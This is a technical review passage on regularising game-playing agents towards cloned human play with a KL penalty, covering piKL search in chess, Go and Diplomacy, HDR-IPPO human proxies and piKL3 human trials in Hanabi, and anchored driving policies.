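The search simulates many possible continuations of a game. At each position it picks the move with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus:

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that chose move a there, and c is a setting. The bonus is large for moves that the prior policy τ favours and the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, the fraction of simulations that chose each move becomes the agent's policy. If τ is a clone of human players, the bonus keeps bringing the search back to moves people would make.

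Grill and colleagues proved that these fractions approximate the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(τ ‖ π)

with λ roughly equal to c/√N. As the number of simulations grows, the values become more reliable and the pull towards τ weakens.

Jacob and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign, but it should be a minus, as in the derivation by Grill and colleagues. A plus would reward the agent for moving away from human play, and the agent could make the objective infinite by never making some move that people make. The main text of the paper by Jacob and colleagues also describes λ as growing with √N, but in its appendix λ shrinks as N grows, in agreement with Grill and colleagues.

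### Strength and human-likeness in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues tested whether an agent penalised for leaving human play gives up strength to stay human-like. They added search to clones without retraining them. In chess they used Maia1900, the clone of players rated 1900 to 1999, and in Go they trained a clone on professional games. The search ran 50 simulations per move, and lowering the parameter c weakened the pull towards the clone. They measured how often each agent's preferred move matched the human's. At each setting of c, the searching agent also played about 1,000 games against the plain clone, with a draw counted as half a win.

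| Setting c | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: score against clone | Go: human moves matched | Go: score against clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With a penalty weight of c = 2, the chess agent matched human moves 1.1 percentage points more often than the clone and took 88 per cent of the available score against it. The gain in accuracy is only about one extra move in 90, but it is at least ten times the standard error. Strength and human-likeness conflict only when the penalty is weak. Reducing c from 2 to 0.5 makes the agent stronger still, but it then predicts human moves less accurately than the clone.

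Both sides sampled their moves from their policies in these games, so blunders by the clone could have inflated the searching agent's score. When Jacob and colleagues made both sides choose their most probable moves much more often, the searching agent still scored 86.1 per cent at c = 2.

The likely explanation is that people plan ahead, so an agent that plans a little resembles them more than one that does not plan. The gains were smaller for weaker players, which fits this explanation. The best setting improved predictions by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points for those around 1500, and 1.1 points for the strongest group. Search improved the choice of the most likely move and also the probabilities given to the other human moves. Earlier researchers had found that search made a chess clone less human-like, but they had used the settings of a standard chess engine, which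 lie outside the range that worked here.

These results show that an agent can play better without playing less like a human. They cannot show that a regularised agent is a better partner, because the tests did not include games against people and chess players do not need to share a convention with their opponent.

### piKL-hedge for simultaneous moves

This kind of tree search does not work when players move simultaneously, as in Diplomacy. Jacob and colleagues therefore added the penalty to Hedge, an older algorithm that finds a policy by playing many imaginary rounds of the same turn. Their version, piKL-hedge, works as follows:

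1. Take up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the clone.
2. Draw one set for each player from that player's current policy.
3. For each player, use a value network to estimate how well every candidate would have done against the orders that the others drew, and update the candidate's average value Q(a).
4. Recalculate each player's policy and return to step 2.

Bakhtin and colleagues write the rule for step 4 as

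π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number κ makes the policy more random in early rounds and then shrinks towards zero. Once it has done so, the rule becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the formula for a single decision. The agent of Jacob and colleagues then plays the average of its policies over all rounds.

One of two theorems about the algorithm guarantees that, in any game with any number of players, the divergence between a player's average policy and the anchor eventually falls to R/λ or less, where R is the range of possible rewards. This limit is loose. In the A/B game with λ = 0.3, it is 3.7, but an agent that always played B would have a divergence of only 2.3. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out the wrong convention at this λ, although the direct calculation does.

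In the other theorem, Jacob and colleagues prove that the players' average policies approach an equilibrium, but only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which excludes Diplomacy and Hanabi. A guarantee about regret still applies to both games. Regret is how much more a player could have earned, after penalties, by using the best single policy throughout, and Bakhtin and colleagues prove that its average per round shrinks towards zero.

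When every player has low regret, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the joint pattern and play something else. This is a weak condition for teamwork. In the A/B game without a penalty, the players could toss one coin and both choose A on heads and B on tails. Each would earn 1.05 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin. But each player's average policy would be 50:50, and two players who follow those averages without a shared coin earn only 0.525 on average.

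Later theory has not removed this difficulty for games in general. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proves that a penalised method can learn a Nash equilibrium from recorded data, but the proof assumes that a separate procedure can compute the equilibrium at each step. The paper's practical algorithm guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

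In Diplomacy, piKL-hedge with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone in games against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent more accurately. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, its average score was 32.9 per cent, compared with 31.3 for the best search agent without a penalty and 7.9 for the clone. Each figure for the search agents has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the advantage over unpenalised search is slight, but staying closer to human play evidently did not make the agent weaker.

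Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty only while the agent was choosing its moves. They left open how the penalty would work during reinforcement learning, where the values come from the agent's own games and change as the agent improves.

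## Training an anchored policy and setting the penalty weight

Using the penalty in reinforcement learning requires a training procedure and a value for the penalty's weight, λ. Dizdarević and colleagues describe a procedure for Hanabi called human-data-regularised independent proximal policy optimisation (HDR-IPPO). They used it to build human proxies that other researchers can test their agents with. They also trained agents with eight values of λ and found that the results depended heavily on it.

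### The HDR-IPPO recipe

1. Train a clone on the human games. The clone has a memory, so its predictions depend on the whole game so far. Hanabi treats all five colours alike, so the researchers shuffled the colour labels in every batch, which gives up to 120 versions of each game.
2. Freeze a copy of the clone as the anchor policy. Its weights never change again.
3. Start the learner from the clone's weights. Add a critic, a small network that estimates how many more points the team will score.
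4. Let copies of the learner play together, in 1,024 games at once. In every situation they reach, calculate the probabilities that the anchor would give to each move.
5. Update the learner so that it earns more reward while staying close to the anchor's probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, regularly checking the learner's divergence from the anchor, its self-play score, its cross-play score with the clone, and its accuracy on held-out human moves.

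Step 5 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each move, PPO calculates an advantage A, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. It also calculates r, the move's new probability divided by its probability when the learner played it. PPO then maximises the average of

min[r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A]

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. If a good move had a probability of 0.30, the learner gains nothing by raising it above 0.36 before it plays new games. This stops one lucky batch from transforming the policy, but it does not limit the total change. A hint that the clone gives 1 per cent of the time could reach 38 per cent after 20 rounds if its probability grew by a fifth in each. In the "independent" version of PPO, each player learns from its own observations and treats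 the other players as part of the environment.

The anchor limits the total change. The learner minimises

loss = (1 − λ) · L + λ · D(anchor ‖ learner)

where L is the PPO loss, which falls as the objective above rises and also includes terms that train the critic and encourage some randomness. With λ = 0 this is ordinary self-play, and with λ = 1 the learner only imitates the anchor. The balance between reward and imitation depends on λ/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.2 gives imitation a quarter of the weight of the PPO loss, and a λ of 0.7 gives it 2.3 times the weight.

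Cornelisse and Vinitsky used the same formula for driving, with λ = 0.06. Cornelisse and colleagues left out the factor (1 − λ) and used a weight of 0.075, which is equivalent to a λ of about 0.07 in the formula above. None of these values carries over to Hanabi, because a game there is worth up to 25 points and a driving scene is worth at most 1.

The penalty is part of the loss rather than the reward. It pulls the learner's probabilities toward the anchor's in each situation the learner reaches, but a move gets no credit for leading to situations where later penalties will be small. In the whole-game objective described earlier, the value of a move included these future penalties.

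An anchor with memory has to process the learner's game from the first move, because its predictions depend on earlier play. Shortcuts in this step make the penalty inaccurate. For example, *Faynt* (2026), which trains agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee with a similar penalty, reuses cached calculations when it evaluates the frozen anchor, so both the penalty and the reported divergence are approximate.

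Step 6 needs all four measures because one can look normal while another shows a problem. Some early divergence is normal. Dizdarević and colleagues saw it rise during the first few updates at every penalty weight, probably because the critic starts untrained. Training the critic alone for a while might reduce this. Divergence that is still rising late in training is more serious because it means the penalty is too weak to keep the learner close to the anchor policy.

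### The human proxies it produced

Dizdarević and colleagues applied the method to the four clones they had trained on all their human games. Each learner made 5 billion moves, which for two players is about 77 million games, or roughly 760 times as many as the humans had played.

| | Two-player proxy 1 | Two-player proxy 2 | Three-player proxy 1 | Three-player proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
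| Average in self-play | 22.55 | 22.97 | 20.88 | 21.21 |
| Games that scored zero | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| The clone's average in self-play | 19.6 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| The clone's average without zero-score games | 22.1 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| Human moves matched by the proxy | 63% | 63% | 43% | 44% |

Nearly all the improvement came from no longer losing games. In the games they survived, the clones already scored about as much as the proxies do, and slightly more with three players. This comparison slightly favours the clones, because the games they survived were probably easier than average. Even so, the result is what we would expect if the clones had the right conventions and failed mainly through fatal mistakes.

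Regularised reinforcement learning reportedly lowered the accuracy of individual proxies by 3 to 8 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent with two players and from 51 to 44 per cent with three, so the 8-point drop reported for one of the two-player proxies may be too high. The three-player learners had weaker penalties and worse clones to improve, and either could explain their larger drop.

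Other checks support the claim that the proxies still play like people. Proxies with different networks and penalty weights score consistently when they play together, which suggests that they share conventions. They also give hints about as often as people do (on 45 to 48 per cent of the turns when they could, compared with 47 to 49 per cent for people) and know about as much about the cards they play. These last two measures are crude, because a pair of agents with a private code could match both.

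The researchers also examined one game move by move, which is more informative about conventions but is a small sample. They judged that 88 per cent of the 66 moves followed the conventions of the hanab.live community. Most of the failures looked like human confusion between two conventions. On the third move, for example, a proxy gave a hint that normally saves a 2 from being discarded, in a position where that convention did not apply. Later it failed three times to play a blue 3 that its partner had signalled was playable.

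### Eight penalty weights compared

The researchers then trained a new two-player clone and used it to start eight learners that differed only in λ. The clone averaged 19.53 in self-play and matched 67.4 per cent of human moves in the test games. Each learner made 20 billion moves, four times as many as the proxies did.

| λ | Human moves matched | Loss on human moves | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Zero-score games | Lowest score |
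|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 7.39 | 143 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 1.37 | 247 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0.73 | 1,351 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 0.63 | 1,599 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0.55 | 1,821 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 0.50 | 1,564 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 0.48 | 1,280 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.47 | 1,166 | 113 | 0 |

All eight learners scored well above the clone in self-play. The average score peaked at 23.42 with λ = 0.13 and was lowest at the two extremes, 0 and 0.70.

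A little regularisation preserves most of the human play. Raising λ from 0 to 0.08 adds 24 percentage points of accuracy, and raising it from 0.08 to 0.70 adds only 10 more. But a weight of 0.01 is too small. The learners with weights of 0 and 0.01 both scored much less with the clone than the clone scores with itself, while the others generally scored more.

Too strong a penalty preserves the clone's fatal mistakes. With λ = 0.70, the learner matched human moves almost exactly as often as the clone did, but it lost all its points in 113 games (2.3 per cent), evidently because it kept some of the clone's blunders.

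The number of perfect games rises more than twelvefold between λ = 0 and λ = 0.20. Although the unpenalised learner maximises only reward, it probably settled on a weaker set of conventions and could not find a better one. Enthusiasts developed the hanab.live conventions over years of play, so in this game the penalty moves the learner towards a solution that is good as well as human.

#### Why the self-play score misleads

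The learner with λ = 0 hardly ever blunders, but it coordinates badly with the clone. Raising λ to 0.70 produces the opposite faults, a learner that uses human conventions but still blunders. A designer who looked only at self-play would find the two about equally disappointing. Zero-score games alone would make the unpenalised learner look as safe as the one with λ = 0.13, and safer than the one with λ = 0.70.

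Self-play scores could be even more misleading with a stronger learning algorithm. Dizdarević and colleagues cite SPARTA, an earlier Hanabi program that averages 24.61 with copies of itself, more than any learner in this experiment. If unpenalised training reached such a score, a designer who relied on self-play would choose λ = 0 and get the policy that plays worst with people.

Accuracy is no better as a single guide. It rises with every increase in λ, so it would select 0.70, or the clone itself.

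#### Choosing a weight

A sensible choice combines the measures:

1. Reject any weight at which the learner scores less with the clone than the clone scores with itself. This removes 0 and 0.01.
2. Reject any weight with too many complete failures. This removes 0.70 and probably 0.50.
3. Among the rest, find the weights with nearly the best self-play results, and choose the largest of them.

For a Hanabi partner, these results suggest a penalty weight of 0.20. Compared with 0.13, it gives more perfect games, a higher minimum score and three more percentage points of accuracy. For a human proxy, 0.30 is also reasonable, because a proxy should reproduce human habits, and three lost games in 5,000 are too few to distinguish its failure rate confidently from that of the learner that lost none.

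The evidence that 0.20 is a better weight than 0.13 is weaker than it appears from the table. With 5,000 games, a difference of 222 perfect games between these two agents is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only one agent was trained at each weight, and a second could perform differently. It is safer to conclude that any weight from about 0.1 to 0.3 works in this setting. A designer with limited computing time would do better to train two or three agents at each of a few widely spaced weights than to test many weights once.

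Short trial runs can also make a weight look safer than it is. With the smaller weights, the policy's divergence from the clone was still growing during training, so a weight that looks safe after a billion moves may not be safe after 20 billion.

Testing learners with the clone is also not an independent check, because the penalty pulls every learner towards the clone during training. If the clone has learned a convention incorrectly, a learner that has copied the error will score well with it. A designer can reduce this problem by testing with a second clone trained on a separate set of games, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked.

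### Starting from the clone or from scratch

HDR-IPPO starts the learner from the clone's weights, so it can play from the first game and the penalty only has to keep it near human play. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their driving policies from random weights and used the clone only as an anchor. The penalty then has to move the learner towards human conventions, so the choice of λ matters more. In the earlier A/B game, two players who start by playing A and B equally often end up near B with no penalty, but near A when λ is 0.1 or more.

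A learner that starts from the clone's weights must have a network of the same size, but one trained from scratch can use a different network. In *SPACER* (2025), Chang, Rangesh and colleagues used an anchor with about 3.2 million parameters to train driving policies with only 65,000. The small policies ran about ten times as many traffic scenes per second.

Chang and colleagues' anchor also sees the entire traffic scene, while the learner sees only what is within 50 metres. The extra information helps the anchor make good predictions, but the learner can then incur a penalty for not reacting to something it cannot see. In Hanabi, such an anchor would be useless as a model of people, because it would know the cards in its own hand, which human players cannot see.

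When reward is rare, starting from the clone seems safer, because a random Hanabi player almost never survives long enough to learn much about the later stages of a game. In driving, a random policy at least reaches some nearby goals by accident. Comparing the two starting points in the same game, with the same penalty, would show how much the choice matters.

### The order of the divergence and very small probabilities

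All three studies that use the λ formula, in Hanabi and in driving, put the anchor first in the KL divergence, whereas Chang and colleagues put the learner first. The two orders favour different policies and also affect training differently.

A network turns a score for each action into a probability, and training adjusts the scores. Suppose the anchor plays A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, but the learner has drifted to playing A only 0.1 per cent of the time. With the anchor first, the penalty pushes up the score for A with a force equal to the difference between the two probabilities of A, about 0.9. With the learner first, the force is only 0.009, because it shrinks along with the learner's probability of playing A. An anchor-first penalty is therefore much better at restoring a human behaviour that the learner has almost lost. If the learner starts from the clone and stays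 close to it, the two forces are almost the same.

Anchor-first penalties are more stable numerically when actions come from a fixed list, because the penalty's gradient with respect to any action's score never exceeds 1 in size, however small the probabilities become. A learner-first penalty can become very large when the anchor gives an action a probability close to zero. A common safeguard is to clip the anchor's probabilities at a chosen floor or to mix in a small share of random play.

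The floor limits the penalty for moves that people never make. Suppose 20 moves are legal and the designer replaces 1 per cent of the anchor's policy with random play. Every move then has a probability of at least 0.0005, so the penalty for always choosing the least human move is at most 7.6 times λ. With λ = 0.25, the maximum is 1.9 points, so the policy would still benefit from adopting an invented signal that gains 2 points. A floor of one in a million raises the maximum penalty to 3.5 points. The floor should therefore be high enough to prevent numerical errors but low enough for the penalty to discourage invented signals.

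The Hanabi networks give illegal moves a probability of zero, so including them in the KL sum means calculating 0 · ln(0/0), which returns an error or an undefined number. The designer should leave these moves out of the sum and out of any random play added to the anchor.

#### A reward for likely actions is not enough

A simpler approach is to add ln τ(a) to the reward, where τ(a) is the anchor's probability for the chosen action. This resembles a KL penalty but pushes the learner towards the anchor's most probable action. If the anchor keeps right 90 per cent of the time, always keeping right earns −0.11 on average, while copying the anchor exactly earns −0.33. The full KL penalty, with the learner's policy as the first argument, also includes an entropy bonus that rewards varied actions and cancels the preference for the most probable one.

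Chang and colleagues compared the two in driving. They measured realism with a composite score for similarity to recorded traffic, and the distance between simulated and recorded paths.

| Training signal | Realism | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| Reward for reaching the goal, plus ln τ(a) | 0.69 | 21.1 |
| Reward for reaching the goal, plus KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 |

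The reward for likely actions did not improve realism, and it made the policy less varied during training. The KL penalty improved both measures. With the KL penalty in place, the researchers removed the reward for reaching the goal and kept only the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and realism rose slightly to 0.74.

### Overconfident anchors

As described earlier, the robot clones of Rudner and colleagues were overconfident away from their demonstrations, which made the penalty too strong there.

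To check that the false certainty was the cause, one experiment fixed an anchor's average actions at a level that earned 60 per cent of the best possible reward and varied only the spread around them, which determines how certain the anchor appears. As the spread shrank, the penalty and the size of the updates grew sharply, and the learner earned less. At even smaller spreads, the numbers became too large for the computer to handle.

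In a second experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to open a door. All the anchors had the same average actions, which succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on their own. When ordinary neural networks predicted the spread around those averages, the trained learner succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time, so the penalty had made it far worse than the anchor alone. When the spread came from a Gaussian process, which predicts a wider spread farther from the data, the learner succeeded nearly every time.

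Several easier remedies were not enough. The false certainty occurred even though the neural-network anchors in these experiments had a minimum spread, and averaging several networks or rewarding uncertainty while training the clone did not fully prevent it. Heavier-tailed distributions, which give extreme actions more probability, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The Gaussian process increases computing time, but not prohibitively. In a simulated running task, each round of training took 12 seconds without it, 16 seconds with it on 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds with it on 15,000. The Gaussian process would be harder to use in Hanabi, where the clone has to interpret millions of moves in the context of the games they came from.

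Putting the anchor first would prevent one part of this failure, because the squared distance between the two average actions would be divided by the square of the learner's spread instead of the anchor's. But the penalty would also encourage the learner to become as narrow as the anchor, and the division would then produce large numbers again.

With a fixed list of actions and the anchor as the penalty's first argument, the updates stay bounded, but an overconfident anchor still pulls the learner towards bad moves. Average accuracy on held-out human games will not reveal this, because those games contain few of the situations where the overconfidence does harm. It is better to collect situations from the learner's own games in which the anchor gives one move a probability above 0.95, then play each one out many times with that move and with the best alternative. If the anchor's move often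 loses, the designer could soften the anchor's probabilities in such situations or reduce λ there.

### Keeping the weight fixed or lowering it

Dizdarević et al. and Cornelisse et al. both kept λ constant throughout training. Lowering it gradually could let the learner settle on human conventions first and then remove the remaining human mistakes, as it would in the A/B game.

Lowering the weight is riskier in larger games. A Hanabi learner's responses to common hints may have settled while its responses to rare ones are still changing, and a lower weight would let the rare ones drift. Divergence rose at small weights in the Hanabi experiment, which suggests that the drift would begin again. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that λ has to be large enough to keep the learner close to the anchor policy throughout training, especially when training is long.

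*Faynt* lowered the penalty weight in a second training run for one of its Melee agents, and added another penalty that takes the divergence in the opposite order. It also removed the game's built-in opponent from training and changed several other settings, so the effect of the lower weight can't be isolated. Fighting games also differ from cooperative tasks in that an agent benefits when its opponent finds its habits hard to read.

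A cautious schedule would start near the top of the workable range and never go below the smallest weight that preserved good cross-play in a full-length run. For the two-player Hanabi learners, that means lowering the weight from about 0.3 to no less than 0.08. The designer should also compare the final agent with one trained at a constant weight, because a schedule adds settings that need tuning and may bring no benefit.

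### Anchors that copy human mistakes

Reinforcement learning corrects an anchor's mistakes when they reduce the reward enough. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that replaying the human actions in their driving data took vehicles off the road more than 12 per cent of the time. The researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions, which presumably caused most of these errors. Learners trained with an anchor cloned from these actions left the road only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. But this rate rose with the penalty weight, so the learners were still copying some of the errors.

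Even a poor anchor can be useful. One of the clones that Cornelisse and colleagues used reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes with replayed human traffic, but the learner anchored to it succeeded in 97 per cent. Learners without an anchor also succeeded in 97 per cent, so the skill came from the reward, but the anchored learner caused only a third as many collisions as they did. Chang and colleagues similarly found that an anchor with a realism score of 0.64 produced a learner that scored 0.73, about the same as learners with much better anchors.

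Driving may be an unusually easy case, because the worst mistakes lower the reward immediately. In Hanabi, a bad hint may lose a point 20 moves later, and the critic has to attribute the loss to the right hint. If it cannot, training will do little to move the policy away from the anchor, and the mistake will remain. This may explain some of the misapplied conventions in the proxy's game.

Cleaning the data helps with mistakes that the reward is slow to correct. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used only the path of the recording car in each scene, because the paths of surrounding vehicles were noisier. When they tested two clones on the recording car, the clone trained on recording cars' paths reached the goal in 73 per cent of scenes, compared with 48 per cent for the clone trained on other vehicles' paths.

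Unlike removing measurement errors, removing games because they ended badly discards useful data. A lost Hanabi game may contain 60 ordinary human moves and one blunder, along with rare examples of how people play when they are down to their last life. If someone can identify the blunder, it is better to remove or correct it and keep the rest. Otherwise, a designer can keep the whole game and choose a λ small enough for the reward to outweigh the blunder's influence on the policy.

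## Modelling partners of mixed skill, with results from human trials

The penalty weight λ can also describe how a person plays. In the formula π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), a player with a large λ chooses mostly by habit, while a player with a small λ avoids moves that are even slightly worse. Strangers in an online game may be of either kind, so Hu and colleagues (Hanabi) and Bakhtin and colleagues (Diplomacy) trained agents with simulated players with a range of λ values, then tested the agents with people.

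### Beginners and experts need different weights

In chess, how strongly a model should be pulled towards the clone to best predict a player's moves depends on the player's strength. When Jacob and colleagues added search to the Maia clones, with a higher c giving a stronger pull, predictions were most accurate at c = 5 for players rated around 1100 and at c = 2 for those rated 1900 to 1999. At c = 1, search lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for the weaker group but raised it by 0.6 points for the stronger group, presumably because stronger players notice smaller differences in value.

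Game theorists have a similar model called quantal response equilibrium, in which players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. Jacob and colleagues point out that piKL-hedge, their search method for simultaneous moves, reduces to this model if the anchor gives every action the same probability. Using a clone as the anchor also accounts for people finding some mistakes more tempting than others.

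An average weight cannot replace the range. Suppose half of all players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 10, and the anchor gives equal probability to a good move and a mistake. The formula then predicts these rates of mistakes:

| Cost of the mistake | Players with λ = 1 | Players with λ = 10 | The mixed group | Everyone with λ = 2.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12% | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 points | Almost 0% | 27% | 13% | 1% |

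A single weight of 2.17 fits the small mistakes exactly but predicts far too few of the serious ones. An agent trained with a partner modelled this way would learn to rely on people in situations where one in eight would make a serious mistake.

In the mixed model, mistakes are also evidence of a partner's skill. A partner who makes the 10-point mistake almost certainly belongs to the λ = 10 group and will probably make others. An agent with a memory could learn to give that partner safer hints.

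### Three uses of the penalty in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues call their method piKL3. It applies a penalty in three places, each with its own weight:

| Step | Anchor | λ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build simulated partners | Clone of human players | Around 1, 2, 5 or 10 | Partners who play better than the clone but still like people |
| Train a best response to them | Clone of human players | 0.1 | Keep the agent from exploiting its partners' quirks |
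| Search during play | The trained best response | 2 | Prevent gross errors in unfamiliar situations |

#### Simulated partners

A player using search in Hanabi has to guess its own cards. Hu and colleagues train a belief model, a network that predicts a player's hand from what the player has seen. For each legal move, the search draws possible hands from this model and plays the game to the end many times, with the current model of human play choosing all later moves. The average final score is the move's value Q(a), which is used in the formula with the clone as the anchor.

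The first step then works as follows:

1. Train a clone on the human games and a belief model on the clone's games.
2. Generate 250,000 games between two searching players. Each player independently draws a λ from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10.
3. Train a new policy to copy these games, with an extra input that indicates which curve the player's λ came from.

The new policy can imitate all four kinds of player without searching. The researchers could have repeated the process, using this policy instead of the clone in the playouts, but one round was enough. They would have kept the original clone as the anchor in every round to prevent drift away from human conventions. Even one round took a lot of computation, because each move required 10,000 playouts and the full set of games occupied 500 graphics processors for 42 hours.

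Jacob and colleagues had already tried this kind of search on games from the same website. In the table, both players search and take the move with the highest resulting probability:

| λ | Human moves matched | Average self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.72 |

With light search (λ = 10), the players matched human moves at least as often as the clone did and averaged 21.98. The improvement was larger when players sampled each move according to its probability. The clone then averaged 8.81, far below the 15.88 of the people it had learned from, and search at λ = 10 raised the clone's average to 15.23.

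Each searching player assumes that its partner is not searching, which is false when both do it. Without a penalty, this false assumption hurts performance, and two searching players scored less than one searching player paired with a clone (19.98 against 22.78). With λ = 0.5, the pair of searching players scored more (23.72 against 23.07), because the penalty keeps both players close enough to the clone for the assumption to be nearly true.

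The simulated partners of Hu and colleagues cover a narrower range of skill than the range of weights suggests. In self-play, the new policy averaged 21.81 when set to play like the λ = 10 group and 22.66 when set to play like the λ = 1 group, both well above the human average. The best response therefore trained with good and very good partners, but none that played like beginners.

#### The altered Q-learning update

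Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action directly. After every move, it adjusts the estimate Q(h, a) for taking action a after history h towards the points just earned plus the estimated value of the next move. Hu and colleagues changed how it picks that next move:

Q(h, a) ← r + γ · Q(h′, a′)

a′ = the action b with the highest Q(h′, b) + λ ln τ(b | h′)

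Here r is the reward, h′ is the history when the agent next moves, and γ is a discount that makes later points count slightly less. Ordinary Q-learning ranks actions by Q alone. The agent also uses the altered rule to choose its moves, except for occasional random moves during training. This rule selects the most probable action under the earlier formula, because taking the logarithm of τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ) and multiplying by λ doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

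The penalty affects which move the agent picks but is not included in Q, so Q remains an estimate of points. With λ = 0.1, the penalty mainly decides between moves of nearly equal value. Suppose the clone gives a normal hint a probability of 0.9 and a strange signal 0.001. The agent uses the signal only if it is worth at least 0.68 points more than the hint, because 0.1 · ln 900 is 0.68. A signal that exploits a small quirk in the partner model would rarely gain that much, though the agent would still choose one that gained two points.

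In each training game, the simulated partner plays like one of the four groups, chosen at random. Hu and colleagues note that repeating the first step many times with the same small λ would eventually produce the same policy, so this step saves computation.

#### Search during play

A person may still lead the agent into situations that none of its simulated partners reached, where its network could choose almost any move. Looking a few moves ahead often exposes the worst mistakes, such as playing a card that loses the last life. During real games, the agent therefore runs 5,000 playouts per move, assuming that its partner plays like the simulated ones.

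This search uses the best response itself as its anchor, and the weight of 2 is high enough that the search keeps most of that policy's choices. An advantage of half a point multiplies the odds of a move by only 1.3, whereas an advantage of 10 points multiplies them by 148.

### One game each with 56 strangers

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response, which was trained with the original clone and no penalty. They recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook advertisements, a board-game forum and two chat groups for enthusiasts. In random order, each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The platform assigned random usernames and disabled chat. To make the agents harder to recognise, the researchers had them pause longer before difficult moves.

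| Testers, by their own description | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

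The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors. The two agents differ by 0.45 points, much less than either standard error, so the trial gives no evidence that piKL3 is the better partner for strangers. Over all 56 games, piKL3 scored 962 points in total and the plain best response scored 937. One newcomer's game, which scored 20, accounts for most of that difference.

Lost games score zero, so scores vary widely between games. If games are independent, reliably detecting a true difference of one point would take about 1,400 games with each agent.

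The two agents scored 2.2 and 2.6 points more than the human experts did with the same testers. This is striking for agents that had never played with these people, but it is uncertain, because each difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points if we treat the three sets of games as independent. Comparing scores tester by tester could be more precise, since everyone played with all three kinds of partner.

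The experts were excellent partners for each other but not for beginners. Hu and colleagues explain that advanced players tend to use a few well-known sets of conventions and to play with people they know. The agents learned from BoardGameArena, where such players are rare, which may be why they scored lower with experts than other experts did.

Beginners and intermediate players scored slightly less with piKL3 than with the plain best response, while experts scored 2.4 points more. These subgroup results do not show that modelling several skill levels helped weaker players. The pattern would make sense for an agent whose simulated partners were all fairly strong, but all of these differences could be due to chance.

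### Repeated games with experts

The researchers suspected that piKL3 would do better with strong players and designed a second trial to test this. Experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. They earned $0.60 per point.

| | Plain best response (111 games) | piKL3 (113 games) | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 0.097 |
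| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 | 0.058 |

Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction; two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. A one-sided test is defensible because Hu and colleagues had predicted the direction, but it makes the evidence look stronger. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in average score runs from about 0.5 points in favour of the plain best response to 2.6 points in favour of piKL3.

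piKL3 is probably somewhat better with experts, but a trial of this size could easily produce such a result by chance. If the advantage is real, it is large enough to matter to players, because each further point is hard to gain near the maximum of 25. Hu and colleagues report that going from 20 to 21 points in training takes about as much time and data as reaching 20 from scratch.

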